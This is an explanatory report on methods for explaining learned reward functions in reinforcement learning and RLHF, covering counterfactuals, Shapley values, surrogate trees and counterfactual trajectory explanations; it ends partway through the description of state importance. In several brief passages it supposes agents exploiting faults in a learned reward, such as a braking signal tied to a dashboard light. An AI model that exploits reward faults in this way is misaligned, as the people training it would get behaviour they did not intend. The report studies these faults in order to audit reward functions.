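# Explaining Learned Reward Functions: The Limits of Counterfactual Explanations and the Transfer of Explainable AI to Reinforcement Learning

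## Learned reward functions and why people try to explain them

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to take actions that earn a high score, which is set by a reward function. A programmer can write this function for a video game in a line or two, such as one point for a hit and nothing otherwise. But nobody knows how to write it for many of the tasks people want machines to do, so researchers fit the function to data instead, using either recordings of people doing the task or people's judgements about which of two attempts is better. The result is a learned reward function, usually a neural network, that scores states, actions or responses. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT are trained partly with this technique.

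A learned reward function can be wrong, and if it is a neural network, nobody can find the mistake by reading its weights. The field of explainable AI develops methods to help people understand the outputs of such models. Most of this work has been on supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples to classify or predict. Since about 2019, a few researchers have tried these methods on reward functions.

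### States, actions and returns

The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. Wehner's *Counterfactual Explanations of Learned Reward Functions*, a 2023 thesis from Delft University of Technology, provides a small example, a 6 × 6 gridworld (a simulated world of square cells) that represents a burning building. The agent, seven people to rescue and some obstacles start in random cells, and a fire extinguisher stands in the bottom right corner. At each of 75 steps, the agent moves one cell, interacts with a neighbouring cell or stands still.

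A state is a full description of the grid at one moment, and an action is one of the agent's options at that moment. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. In this building, the same action in the same state always has the same result. The reward function $R(s, a, s')$ assigns a number to taking action $a$ in state $s$ and reaching state $s'$. Wehner set it to +10 for rescuing a person and +1 for each step of using the extinguisher. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, and a partial trajectory is a stretch of that sequence. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions.

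What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of rewards from the present step onwards. Later rewards count for less, by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

As *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, without a discount the sum could grow without limit in a task that never ends. An optimal policy is one that achieves the highest expected return, so the discount also affects which behaviour is best. Suppose the agent stands on the extinguisher's cell and a person waits three cells away. Rescuing the person takes three steps and earns 0, 0 and 10, while staying put earns 1, 1 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the return is 8.1 for the rescue and 2.71 for staying. With $\gamma = 0.3$, it is 0.9 for the rescue and 1.39 for staying, so over these three steps an agent with the same reward function gets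 a higher return by not rescuing the person.

### Two ways to learn a reward

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples of tasks for which it is hard to write a suitable reward. A programmer can try a rough approximation, but the agent will then often score well on it without doing what the programmer wanted.

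Inverse reinforcement learning gets the reward from demonstrations. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a policy; the inverse problem starts from behaviour and looks for a reward function under which that behaviour would make sense. Wehner states it as a maximum-likelihood problem. Given a set $D$ of expert trajectories $\tau$, find the network weights $\theta$ that make those trajectories most probable:

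$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim D}\left[\log p_\theta(\tau)\right]$$

Here $p_\theta(\tau)$ is the probability of a trajectory for someone who acts more or less optimally under the reward function $R_\theta$. Wehner's experiments use a variant called adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains two networks against each other. One is a policy, which learns to produce trajectories that pass for the expert's. The other contains the reward function and learns to distinguish the expert's trajectories from the imitations. As the imitations improve, the reward function has to capture finer features of the expert's behavior.

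People cannot demonstrate a task they cannot perform, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a nonhuman body, but they can often still recognise a good attempt. Preference learning relies on this ability. Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of clips of an agent, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. The contractors could also call the clips equal or decline to compare them. The agent kept training on the current reward estimate, its new behaviour supplied more clips, and the reward network was refitted as comparisons accumulated. Each task required between 30 minutes and five hours of human work.

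To turn choices into numbers they used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from paired comparisons. If $\hat r$ is the estimated reward, and $o_t$ and $a_t$ are the agent's observation and action at step $t$ of a clip, the probability that a person prefers clip $\sigma^1$ to clip $\sigma^2$ is

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

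Only the difference between the two totals matters. Equal totals give 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73% and a lead of 2 about 88%, much as a gap in Elo points between two chess players predicts who will win. Training adjusts $\hat r$ so that the formula assigns high probability to the choices people actually made. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people slip even when one clip is obviously better; with that assumption the predicted probability never rises above 95%. And since the comparisons leave the zero point of the scale open, they fixed it by normalising the rewards. (This is a mild case of a wider problem, that several different reward functions can fit the same data equally well.)

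Language models use the same formula with whole responses in place of clips. A reward model $r(x, y)$ takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and produces one number, which developers read off at the last token (word or word fragment) of the response. For a preferred response $y^w$ and a rejected one $y^l$, the training loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^w) - r(x, y^l)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes this as the standard recipe, and adds that the preference labels may come from human annotators, from a prompted language model or from both. The language model then trains against the reward model's scores, a procedure known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places RLHF within one of three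 kinds of training that follow a model's initial training on text. The other two are instruction tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the answer. Learned rewards therefore matter most for qualities that no program can check, such as tone and style. Lambert calls the reward signal in RLHF "at best a proxy objective".

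The proxy can go wrong for several reasons. Demonstrators are not fully rational, and an algorithm that sees only their behaviour cannot separate what they want from their mistakes. Learning from comparisons has a similar weakness. The Bradley-Terry model treats human error as random, and *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for preference-based reinforcement learning, warns that systematic biases outside the model can spoil the inference. The learned reward can also rely on spurious correlations. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) describes a system that learns to drive from human drivers. A dashboard indicator lights up whenever the driver brakes, and the system comes to reward braking when the indicator is on, although the light is not why the human brakes. Finally, *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek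 and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) notes that human values differ between people, change over time and depend on context, so one fitted function may match nobody's values very well.

### Why look at the reward and not only at the agent

Researchers commonly check a learned reward function indirectly, by training an agent on it and watching rollouts, which are runs of the trained agent. Michaud and colleagues object that a bad rollout has two possible causes. If the agent in the burning building spends all 75 steps at the extinguisher, the learned reward function may overvalue the extinguisher, or it may be good and the agent never discovered in training that rescues earn more reward. The rollout looks the same either way, but fixing the first problem requires better data about what people want, while fixing the second requires better training.

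Good rollouts can mislead as well. A car trained to brake when a dashboard light is on may drive acceptably as long as the light works, and its behaviour won't reveal the fault until the light fails. Developers can also use the same reward function to train other agents, which inherit its faults.

Researchers can test a learned reward function directly by measuring its distance from the true reward function. This works for benchmarking an algorithm on a task whose true reward is known, but it is not much use in practice, because people learn rewards when they cannot write the true one down. Inspecting a learned reward function doesn't require a full specification of the true one. Somebody who could never specify a good reward for driving may still see at once that a dashboard light should not earn any. Wehner imagines a loop in which a person sees explanations of the learned reward function,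 notices where it departs from their own judgement, and supplies new demonstrations to correct it.

Michaud and colleagues also argue that inspecting an agent's reward function should become easier relative to understanding its policy as agents grow more capable. They expect policies to become harder to understand, while the complexity of what humans want stays roughly constant or grows slowly. They use an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a visitor to an unfamiliar city gets a lift to the airport from a local friend. The visitor cannot predict a single turn but can confidently predict where the car will end up, because the objective is simple even though the means of reaching it are not.

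This is a forecast rather than a finding, and Michaud and colleagues limit its scope, since they expect human objectives to be too complicated to describe by hand. The simplicity also belongs to the objective people have in mind, whereas an auditor has to inspect a network fitted to data, with whatever shortcuts the data allowed. For language models, that network is itself a transformer, like the model it trains, so looking at the reward probably offers less of an advantage there than the airport story suggests. Studying policies also remains useful, because Michaud and colleagues still want to examine them for faults that come from imperfect training, and because an agent may end up pursuing something other than the reward it trained on.

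### Built-in, post-hoc and counterfactual explanations

Built-in (or intrinsic) interpretability means restricting a reward function from the start to a form that people can read, such as a decision tree, which is a series of simple questions about the input that ends in a number. Wehner and colleagues warn that such restrictions can reduce performance. Post-hoc explanation leaves the trained model as it is and produces an explanation afterwards. Developers keep the more capable network, but they have to check whether the explanation is true of it. For example, one post-hoc method trains a decision tree to imitate the network, and Michaud and colleagues point out that the network may contain faults that the simpler copy lacks.

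Counterfactual explanation is a post-hoc method that comes from a legal debate over whether the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) thought it was extremely hard to explain the inner workings of a model with millions of variables to a layperson, and that companies had reasons not to try. They proposed instead to describe how the decision depends on the facts that went into it. For example, if a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 a year, the explanation is that the bank would have offered the loan if their income had been £45,000.

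A counterfactual explanation has this general form: a model returned score $p$ because certain variables had the values $(v_1, v_2, \dots)$; if those values had been $(v_1', v_2', \dots)$ and everything else had stayed the same, the score would have been $p'$. Ideally the change is as small as possible, so that the explanation describes what Wachter and colleagues, borrowing from philosophy, call the "closest possible world" with a different outcome. They did not treat this as a strict rule, because the smallest change may involve something the applicant cannot alter, and several varied counterfactuals may be more useful than the nearest one.

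Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different result next time. These aims all concern one person and one decision, so an applicant who learns about the £45,000 has what they need, even if they know nothing about how the bank treats anyone else. But someone auditing a reward function wants to know how it will score situations that have not come up yet, so a single counterfactual is useful to them only as evidence about the function as a whole.

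### What counts as understanding

Wehner and colleagues define understanding by prediction. An explainee, meaning the person or model that receives the explanations, understands a learned reward function to the extent that it can predict the rewards of unseen cases. Applying this definition does not require knowing the true reward, and memorising the examples is not enough to count as understanding. The same test works for a person and for a neural network standing in for one, though Wehner and colleagues tested only a network, whose predictions reached a correlation of at most 0.60 with the actual rewards. This report uses "understanding" in this sense from here on.

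Prediction is still open to question as a test of understanding, because the score depends on which unseen cases are tested. In the driving example, suppose an explainee believes that the function rewards braking. On ordinary traffic data, this explainee predicts every reward correctly, since the indicator lights up whenever the car brakes. The explainee therefore counts as understanding the function completely while missing the light's effect, the one fact about the function that matters for safety. Conversely, a person might predict rewards poorly overall but still notice that the dashboard light has an effect it should not have, which is enough to contest the function and start correcting it.

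## Moving explanation methods from supervised to reinforcement learning

A model that decides on loans and an agent that plays a game both take in a list of features and return one output, using a neural network that makes the output hard to explain. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) argue in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* that, because of this similarity, researchers can carry many methods over from supervised learning with little change. A black-box method only needs to feed the model inputs and read its outputs, so it works as easily on a policy as on a classifier. Researchers have already applied saliency maps to reinforcement learning, as well as LIME and SHAP, two tools that score how much each input feature contributed to an output.

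But a method can run without giving people the explanation they want. Gajcin and Dusparic describe a gridworld where the agent has to pick up a key of any colour, carry it to the lock of the same colour and open it. Some squares are ice, and stepping on one carries a small chance of a large penalty. Suppose a user asks why the agent just moved right. Perhaps it picked up the blue key some time ago, or it is heading for the blue lock several moves away, or it is crossing the ice because it prefers speed to safety. A saliency map can only highlight squares in the current grid, so it can't express any of these reasons.

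### What changes with sequences

Gajcin and Dusparic list four differences between supervised and reinforcement learning. Supervised learning treats its examples as independent, while an agent's current state depends on earlier states and actions. The causes of a decision can therefore lie many steps in the past, or in a future the agent is working towards. An explanation may also need to mention goals, plans or unexpected events as well as input features. Finally, many supervised methods use the training set to judge whether an input is realistic, but an agent that learns by trial and error has no training set.

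How much these differences matter depends on whether the explanation is of a policy, a value function or a reward function. All four matter for a policy. A value function estimates the expected return from a state if the agent keeps following a given policy, so an explanation of its output has to account for that policy too. A reward function $R(s, a, s')$ is simpler because its output depends on only one step, and past events can affect it only if the state records them. A learned reward function also has a training set of demonstrations or comparisons, although this data doesn't include a reward for each step.

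Gajcin and Dusparic suggest replacing the missing training set with states collected by running the policy. This works when the explanation changes only the features of a state, but if it changes the agent's goal, the current policy may never visit the relevant states. Anyone auditing a reward function has a similar problem, because the next agent trained on that function may visit states that the current agent avoids.

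Reachability is another problem. Supervised learning methods usually treat a counterfactual that resembles the original input as easy to reach. Gajcin and Dusparic give a chess example in which this assumption fails. They used FACE, a method that looks for counterfactuals in well-populated regions of the data, to find a position in which moving a piece from c4 to c8 would be the best move. The result was very similar to the original position, but no sequence of legal moves leads from one to the other, so a player could not use it as advice.

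Unlike a player, someone auditing a reward function doesn't have to get from one position to the other, so an unreachable counterfactual may still be informative. For example, the learned driving reward from the previous section rewards braking because a dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The most useful counterfactual is a car that brakes while the light stays off. This never happens while the light works, so a method that requires realistic inputs would reject it. However, a network's output may mean very little when the input is far from anything in its training data. Wehner and colleagues avoid part of this problem by comparing two continuations that the agent could carry out from the same starting state.

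### Counterfactuals redefined

A counterfactual explanation in the form that Wachter and colleagues gave it has two parts: variables that take different values, and a score that changes as a result. Gajcin and Dusparic ask what these should be when the model is an agent. For the variables they draw on an earlier account of what causes an agent's decisions, and arrive at five answers:

- Features of the state. This is what existing methods vary, and it suits simple games where everyone knows the goal.
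- The goal. A passenger in a self-driving taxi may wonder why it is taking a detour, and the explanation is that it is on its way to pick up somebody else. With the goal of delivering the current passenger, it would have taken the shorter route.
- The objective, meaning which of several competing aims the agent prefers. A car that failed to slow down and hit the vehicle ahead would have braked if it had preferred safety to speed.
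- An outside event. If nothing had blocked the shorter road, the car would have taken it.
- Expectations, such as laws and social conventions, that lead the agent away from its main aim.

Gajcin and Dusparic propose that the score can be a single action, a plan or a whole policy. A passenger in a self-driving car is unlikely to ask why it changed its steering angle slightly, but may well ask why it chose one route over another. Five kinds of variable and three kinds of score give 15 kinds of counterfactual question. The two reinforcement learning methods they review both generate altered game states, and answer only the question that pairs features with actions.

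The search for a good counterfactual changes too. Gajcin and Dusparic write the original method from supervised learning as minimising

$$L(x') = \lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

where $x$ is the original input, $x'$ the changed one, $f$ the model and $y'$ the desired output. The first term pushes the output towards $y'$, the second keeps $x'$ close to $x$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. For an agent, they argue, the distance $d$ should also reflect how many steps separate the two states, and they know of no efficient way to compute this in a large environment. They also want the search to take account of chance, because the same actions may not lead to the same place twice. In one respect reinforcement learning has an advantage. A supervised method needs somebody to tell it that a person cannot acquire a master's degree without getting older, whereas an environment enforces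 its own causal rules, and a method that changes states only through available actions will respect them.

In this scheme, the reward function is closer to a variable and isn't one of the three scores, since an agent's goals and objectives are largely what people want a reward function to encode. "The car would have braked if it had preferred safety" is a claim about what the agent would do under a different reward function, and checking it means finding the policy for that function, often by training again. A counterfactual about the reward function itself takes much less computation, because it only requires changing the state or action and running the network once more to get the new reward. But the new reward alone doesn't show which action the agent would take.

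The table below sets out the main families of methods, with what goes in and what comes out in each setting.

| Method | Supervised learning | Policy | Reward function | What breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals | Changed input → new prediction | Changed state, goal or objective → new action, plan or policy | Changed step or partial trajectory → new reward | The changed state may be out of reach or impossible, and a new reward does not reveal the new behaviour |
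| Attribution | Input features → each one's share of the prediction | State features → each one's share of an action's probability | Features of a step → each one's share of the reward | Correlated features share credit, and actions, value estimates and performance need separate calculations |
| Surrogates | Inputs and the model's outputs → a simpler imitation | States and chosen actions → a tree or program that acts similarly | Steps and their rewards → a tree that gives similar rewards | The imitation can miss rare cases, and small errors in it can change behaviour |
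| Built-in interpretability | Labelled examples → a readable classifier | Experience in the environment → a readable policy | Demonstrations or comparisons → a readable reward function | Performance may drop, and the result is only as readable as its features |

### Shapley values, worked through

Shapley values show how researchers can apply an explanation method to reinforcement learning and get an answer to the wrong question. Shapley proposed them in game theory in 1953 as a way to divide the result of a joint effort fairly among the players. Suppose parties A and B each have 49 seats in a parliament of 100, party C has two, and a vote needs a majority. The parties can join a coalition one at a time in six different orders, and in each order the second party to join turns a losing coalition into a winning one. Each party is second in two of the six orders, so each has a Shapley value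 of one third, and party C has as much power as the others despite having only two seats.

In general, let $F$ be the set of players and $v(C)$ the result that a group $C$ achieves on its own. Player $i$ receives

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big(v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big)$$

which is the average difference that $i$ makes on joining, over all orders. Shapley proved that no other division meets four conditions together. The shares add up to the total, players who contribute equally receive equal shares, a player who never makes a difference receives nothing, and shares in a combination of games are the same combination of the separate shares.

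To explain a model, researchers treat its input features as the players and its output as the result. They then have to decide what $v(C)$ means, because a network has no defined output when only some of its inputs are known. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek found in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) that earlier researchers had run the SHAP package on an agent's policy or value function without working out what the resulting numbers meant. The same three researchers extended their analysis in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025), which separates an agent's behaviour, the outcomes it achieves and predictions of those outcomes.

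In the example, a car follows road signs, and the state has two features, the direction and the distance shown on the sign. The first sign points right and shows 10 miles. The car turns right and reaches a second sign, which points left and shows 2 miles. It turns left and arrives. Each turn has a reward of −1 and arrival has a reward of 10, with no discount, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. Turning left at the first junction would have been just as good, because that route is equally long.

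How much do the direction and the distance contribute at the first junction? It depends on what one wants to explain.

| Quantity at the first junction | Neither feature known | One or both known | Share of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: probability of turning right | 0.5 | 1 | +0.25 |
| Outcome: return the car achieves | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Prediction: estimate of that return | 8.5 | 8 | −0.25 |

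To explain the car's behaviour, we start with a car that knows neither feature. It turns right half of the time, its average over the whole trip. Either feature alone identifies the junction, so whichever is added first raises the probability of turning right by 0.5 and the other adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature 0.25. To explain the outcome, Beechey and colleagues let the car act on partial information at this junction and normally everywhere else, then compute its return. Both turns are equally good, so knowing the sign doesn't change the return. To explain the prediction, they keep the car's behaviour fixed and vary only what an observer knows. An observer who doesn't know which junction the car has reached expects 8.5, the average of 8 and 9. Learning that the car is still 10 miles away lowers this estimate to 8.

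In symbols, if $s_C$ stands for the known features of state $s$, the three definitions of $v(C)$ are

$$\mathbb{E}[\pi(S, a) \mid S_C = s_C], \qquad \mathbb{E}_{\mu_C}[G_t \mid S_t = s], \qquad \mathbb{E}[\hat V(S) \mid S_C = s_C]$$

Here $\pi(S, a)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $S$, and $\hat V$ is the value estimate. The policy $\mu_C$ uses only the known features in state $s$ and follows the original policy elsewhere. Only the middle expression lets the missing information change the agent's actions and then measures the resulting drop in return. At the second junction, a wrong turn takes the car off the map for a return of −1, so guessing yields an average of 4 instead of 9, and the two features each receive a value of 2.5.

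Confusing these quantities leads to bad conclusions. In noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent, an optimal agent always draws, so its value function is zero everywhere and attribution on that function scores every square zero. The outcome calculation gives the most credit to the opponent's two squares, which show the agent that it has to block. Beechey and colleagues also describe a small gridworld where the best move is always north, yet attribution on the value function gives the vertical coordinate a score of −0.5 in one state, although knowing that coordinate never changes what the agent does or earns.

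None of the three calculations explains the reward function, but we can apply the same formula to it, with the immediate reward as the output. The car receives −1 at the first junction and 9 at the second, an average of 4, so at the first junction each feature of the sign gets a score of −2.5. This is odd because the reward depends on arriving, not on the signs. The signs get a score only because they reveal where the car is.

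The oddity comes from how the calculation fills in unknown features. Beechey and colleagues mostly use a conditional average, taken over the states in which the known features have their actual values. The alternative, a marginal average, fills in the unknown features as if they were independent of the known ones. For policies, they prefer the conditional average because the marginal one can combine features into states that cannot exist, where a policy's output means little.

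That preference may need to be reversed when auditing a reward function. Suppose the driving reward is 1 when the dashboard light is on and 0 otherwise, the driver brakes half of the time, and the light is on exactly when the car brakes. With conditional averages, knowing either the braking or the light fixes the reward, so each gets 0.25 when the car brakes, and braking looks as important as the light. With marginal averages, the light gets 0.5 and braking gets 0, which is correct because the reward depends only on the light. This calculation has to evaluate the reward for a car that brakes with its light off. Conditional averages, the safer choice for a policy, therefore hide the fault here. Marginal averages reveal it, but they rely on the network giving meaningful outputs for situations absent from its training data.

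An auditor also wants to know how a feature affects rewards in general. Averaging the feature's conditional Shapley values over the distribution that defines them always gives zero, because the values measure departures from an average. Beechey and colleagues prove the same result for Shapley values that explain an agent's behaviour and predictions, averaged over all the states the agent visits. Any summary therefore has to use something else, such as the absolute size of the values.

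Calculating Shapley values exactly also takes a lot of computation, because the formula runs over every subset of features and each subset requires an average over states. Beechey and colleagues regard a 4 × 4 game of Minesweeper, with about 175,000 states and 16 features, and therefore 65,536 subsets, as close to the limit of exact calculation. In their 2025 framework, they outline how sampling could replace the exact sums but do not test how well it works. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses this problem.

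### Simpler models in place of the network

Attribution describes individual outputs and leaves the network as it is, while a surrogate model is meant to make the whole function readable. For the burning building in the previous section, a decision tree could express the reward function with two questions, and a reader could predict every reward from it. If the agent rescued a person, the reward is 10. If it didn't, the reward is 1 if it used the extinguisher and 0 otherwise.

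The tree is this short only because its tests use the right concepts. A tree whose only inputs are the contents of 36 cells and the agent's action has no feature called "rescue". It has to check positions to determine whether a person was standing next to the agent, with separate branches for the many places where this can happen. Such a tree might give exactly the same rewards as the network and be almost as hard to read. Somebody can supply better features by hand, but then the explanation assumes that the network's reward depends on those features, which is part of what an auditor wants to find out.

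Experience with policies gives some idea of how much accuracy a surrogate loses. Gajcin and Dusparic review a surrogate that Coppens and colleagues trained to imitate an agent in a benchmark based on the Mario games. It was a soft decision tree, in which each branching point weighs the input features with a small formula instead of asking one yes-or-no question. A deeper tree earned more reward, but its decision paths were longer and harder to follow, and the tree did not match the network it imitated. Verma and colleagues, however, searched for programs in a readable language that imitate a network's policy, and in a car-racing game their programs performed about as well as the network. The closest example to a reward surrogate is probably a tree by Liu and colleagues that approximates an agent's action values, because it also has to reproduce numbers and not only choices.

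Average accuracy is a poor measure of whether a surrogate for a reward function is good enough. Suppose the dashboard light fails in one of every 1,000 cases of braking. A tree that tests only whether the car is braking matches the light-based reward in 99.9% of those cases but omits the fault. Michaud and colleagues' warning that a simple copy may lack the network's faults applies most strongly to faults like this, which are rare in the surrogate's training data. An agent trained on the network's reward may still find them, because it searches for whatever earns reward.

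Fitting a readable reward function from the start avoids this gap because the agent trains on the same tree that people inspect. The tree can replace the network in the Bradley-Terry formula, but hard yes-or-no questions don't suit the gradual adjustments by which networks learn. Soft branching points suit them better but are harder to read. A simple tree can also make learning harder for the agent, because it gives the same reward to every step that ends in the same leaf. A network can raise the reward gradually as the agent gets closer to a person, which a tree can only imitate by adding more leaves.

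In reward decomposition, Juozapaitis and colleagues, whose work Gajcin and Dusparic also review, split the reward into named parts that add up to the total and have the agent learn a separate value for each part. In the earlier choice between the rescue and the extinguisher, with a discount factor of 0.9 over three steps, going to the rescue is worth 8.1 from the rescue part and nothing from the extinguisher part, while staying is worth 2.71 from the extinguisher part and nothing from the rescue part. This explains both the reward and the choice with the same numbers, but the method requires knowing the parts in advance. A network fitted to people's comparisons returns a single number and is not guaranteed to contain separate parts of this kind.

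Most of this research has been about policies. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers up to 2024 and sorts them by whether they explain the agent's policy, a particular sequence of its interactions with the environment, or a single action. It lists 54 works that learn a policy in readable form, 10 of them as decision trees, and 34 that train a readable surrogate of an existing policy, half of them as trees. The survey includes reward decomposition as a way to explain actions, but it has no category for explaining the reward function itself.

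Methods for explaining reward functions may still exist, because Saulières searched for methods that explain agents, and a paper about a reward function alone could easily fall outside that search. Earlier surveys also disagree on how to classify the field. One, by Milani and colleagues, has a category for the experiences and the parts of the decision process that led to an agent's behaviour. Those parts include the reward function, but it is still used to explain what the agent does.

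### Does a reward function need its own methods?

Supervised explanation methods are in some ways better suited to reward functions than to policies. A reward function takes a list of features and returns a number, so in supervised learning terms it is a regression model, and attribution, surrogates and counterfactuals all apply to it directly. It also avoids most of the difficulties that led Gajcin and Dusparic to redefine counterfactuals for agents, because it doesn't plan and its output doesn't depend on events many steps away. Wehner and colleagues therefore think it is worth adapting explainable-AI methods to learned reward functions, even though their own explanations fell well short of providing a full understanding.

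The objection is that nobody wants a reward function just for its numbers. Developers use it to train an agent, so its outputs matter through the behaviour they produce. *Value Alignment Verification* (2020) builds this idea into its definition of alignment. A robot with reward function $R'$ that always acts optimally is exactly aligned with a human whose reward function is $R$, in a given environment, if

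$$\mathrm{OPT}(R') \subseteq \mathrm{OPT}(R)$$

where $\mathrm{OPT}$ stands for the set of optimal policies. Every policy that is best by the robot's standard must also be best by the human's. The size of the rewards does not appear in the definition. If $R'$ is simply ten times $R$, every reward except zero is different and the robot is still perfectly aligned. And if $R'$ is zero everywhere, the human's preferred policy is optimal under it, but so is every other policy, including the worst, so the robot is not aligned.

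In the burning building example, the size of an error in the learned reward function can be a poor guide to its effect on the agent's behaviour. Over three steps, the rescue is worth 8.1 and staying at the extinguisher, at 1 point per step, is worth 2.71. If the learned function gives 2 points per step for the extinguisher instead, staying is worth 5.42, and the agent still does better by going to the rescue. At 3 points per step, staying is worth 8.13, and over these three steps the agent does better by leaving the person in the fire. Now suppose the extinguisher reward is correct but the function gives 100 points for a rescue instead of 10. The error is 90 points, yet the agent still chooses the rescue. Someone comparing the learned rewards with their own judgement would notice the 90-point error first and might overlook the extra 2 points for the extinguisher.

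An explanation of rewards is therefore not a complete audit, but explaining only the policy also has a weakness. The definition of alignment shows why, since it applies only to one environment and to a robot that acts optimally. A policy can look harmless if the dashboard light always works and training never led the agent to exploit the reward. The reward still depends on the light, and a method that varies the reward function's inputs can find this dependence before any agent does. Determining whether the dependence would change an agent's behavior requires a further calculation with a discount factor, an environment and a policy. None of the supervised methods includes this calculation.

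## How counterfactual trajectories are generated

Wehner and colleagues explain a reward function by showing pairs of examples. In the simplest pair, a car drives straight ahead and receives a reward of 4, but it would have received 2 if it had swerved towards the other lane. The reward of 4 is hard to interpret on its own, but the comparison suggests that the function penalises swerving, or perhaps driving close to the other lane. Further pairs could show which.

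### What an explanation contains

Each pair is a counterfactual trajectory explanation (CTE) and has the form

$$\{(t_{org}, \bar r_{org}),\ (t_{cf}, \bar r_{cf})\}$$

The original, $t_{org}$, is a stretch of a run that an agent has already completed. The counterfactual, $t_{cf}$, starts in the same state $s_n$ but continues with different actions. Each comes with the average reward per step under the learned function $R_\theta$:

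$$\bar r = \frac{1}{|t|}\sum_{(s,a)\in t} R_\theta(s,a)$$

where $|t|$ is the number of steps. To produce a CTE, the method needs $R_\theta$, a policy $\pi_\theta$ trained on it and a full run of that policy, which lasts 75 steps in the burning building. It then has to choose which stretch of the run to explain and what the agent does in the alternative.

Wehner and colleagues vary whole stretches of behaviour rather than single states, for two reasons. Changing one state can fail to show how the function rewards a plan that takes several steps, such as leaving the extinguisher to reach a person. An edited state may also be unreachable, like the chess position in the previous section. Wehner tried the simpler single-state method early on, adding or removing objects at random and showing the change that affected the reward most. The results seemed useful but lacked variety.

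They use the average reward so that stretches of different lengths are comparable. But an average hides which step mattered. Rewards of 0, 0 and 10 have the same average as three rewards of 3.33. Adding two steps with zero reward to the first stretch would lower its average to 2.

Both stretches start in the same state and the building follows fixed rules, so the difference in actions fully accounts for the difference in average reward. The comparison still doesn't show what the reward function responds to, because different actions change where the agent stands, how far it is from the nearest person and how many people still need rescuing. Any of these could have changed the reward.

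### Six criteria for a good explanation

An agent can continue from any state in a huge number of ways, and a reader would learn very little from most of them. Wehner and colleagues collected nine criteria for good counterfactuals from earlier research. Three of them, including respect for cause and effect, hold automatically because the counterfactual consists of legal actions, but the other six each need a formula.

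This example uses invented positions and the ground-truth reward function, which gives 10 points per rescue and 1 point per step at the extinguisher. The experiments explain a learned function, whose rewards are less regular. The agent starts in column 5, row 5, with a person in column 2 of the same row and the extinguisher in column 6, row 6. In the original trajectory, the agent moves left twice and then rescues the person, earning rewards of 0, 0 and 10, an average of 3.33. In the counterfactual trajectory, it moves right, steps down onto the extinguisher and stays there, earning rewards of 0, 1 and 1, an average of 0.67.

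Validity is the size of the difference in average reward:

$$\text{Validity} = \lvert \bar r_{org} - \bar r_{cf} \rvert$$

In the illustration it is 2.67. A larger difference gives the reader more to explain, so the method maximises it.

Proximity means that the two stretches should be similar, since otherwise the counterfactual is just another unrelated example. Wehner and colleagues measure it with the modified Hausdorff distance, a way of comparing two sets of points. For each step in one stretch, they find the most similar step in the other and average these distances. They then do the same in the opposite direction and keep the larger result:

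$$\mathrm{MHD}(A,B) = \max\left(\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\min_{b \in B}\mathrm{dist}(a,b),\ \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B}\min_{a \in A}\mathrm{dist}(a,b)\right)$$

The distance between two steps is a weighted sum,

$$\mathrm{dist}(a,b) = 1.5\,d_{player} + 0.5\,d_{action} + d_{people}$$

Here $d_{player}$ is the number of cells between the agent's two positions, counted along rows and columns. The second term, $d_{action}$, is 0 if the agent takes the same action and 1 if it doesn't. The third term is the edit distance between the two lists of people's positions, which measures how much one list has to change to match the other.

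In the illustration, the first steps of the two stretches start from the same cell but use different actions, so they are 0.5 apart. The original's second and third steps start one and two cells further away, and their distances to their closest matches are 2 and 3.5. The three distances average 2, and the calculation in the other direction also gives 2. The method is designed to keep this number small.

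Diversity compares a candidate with the CTEs the reader has already seen. It sums the candidate's average difference in length from the three earlier CTEs closest in length, its average difference in starting time from the three closest in starting time, and a bonus that is larger for the less common direction. A CTE is upward if the counterfactual scores higher than the original and downward if it scores lower. With $u$ upward and $d$ downward CTEs so far, the bonus is $d/(u+d)$ for an upward candidate and $u/(u+d)$ for a downward one. The illustration is downward, so its bonus would be 0.75 after three upward CTEs and one downward. In the thesis, Wehner also compares starting states.

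State importance favours starting points where the choice of action matters. If a policy strongly prefers some actions to others in a state, that state is probably critical. Wehner and colleagues say that they measure this with negative entropy, which is
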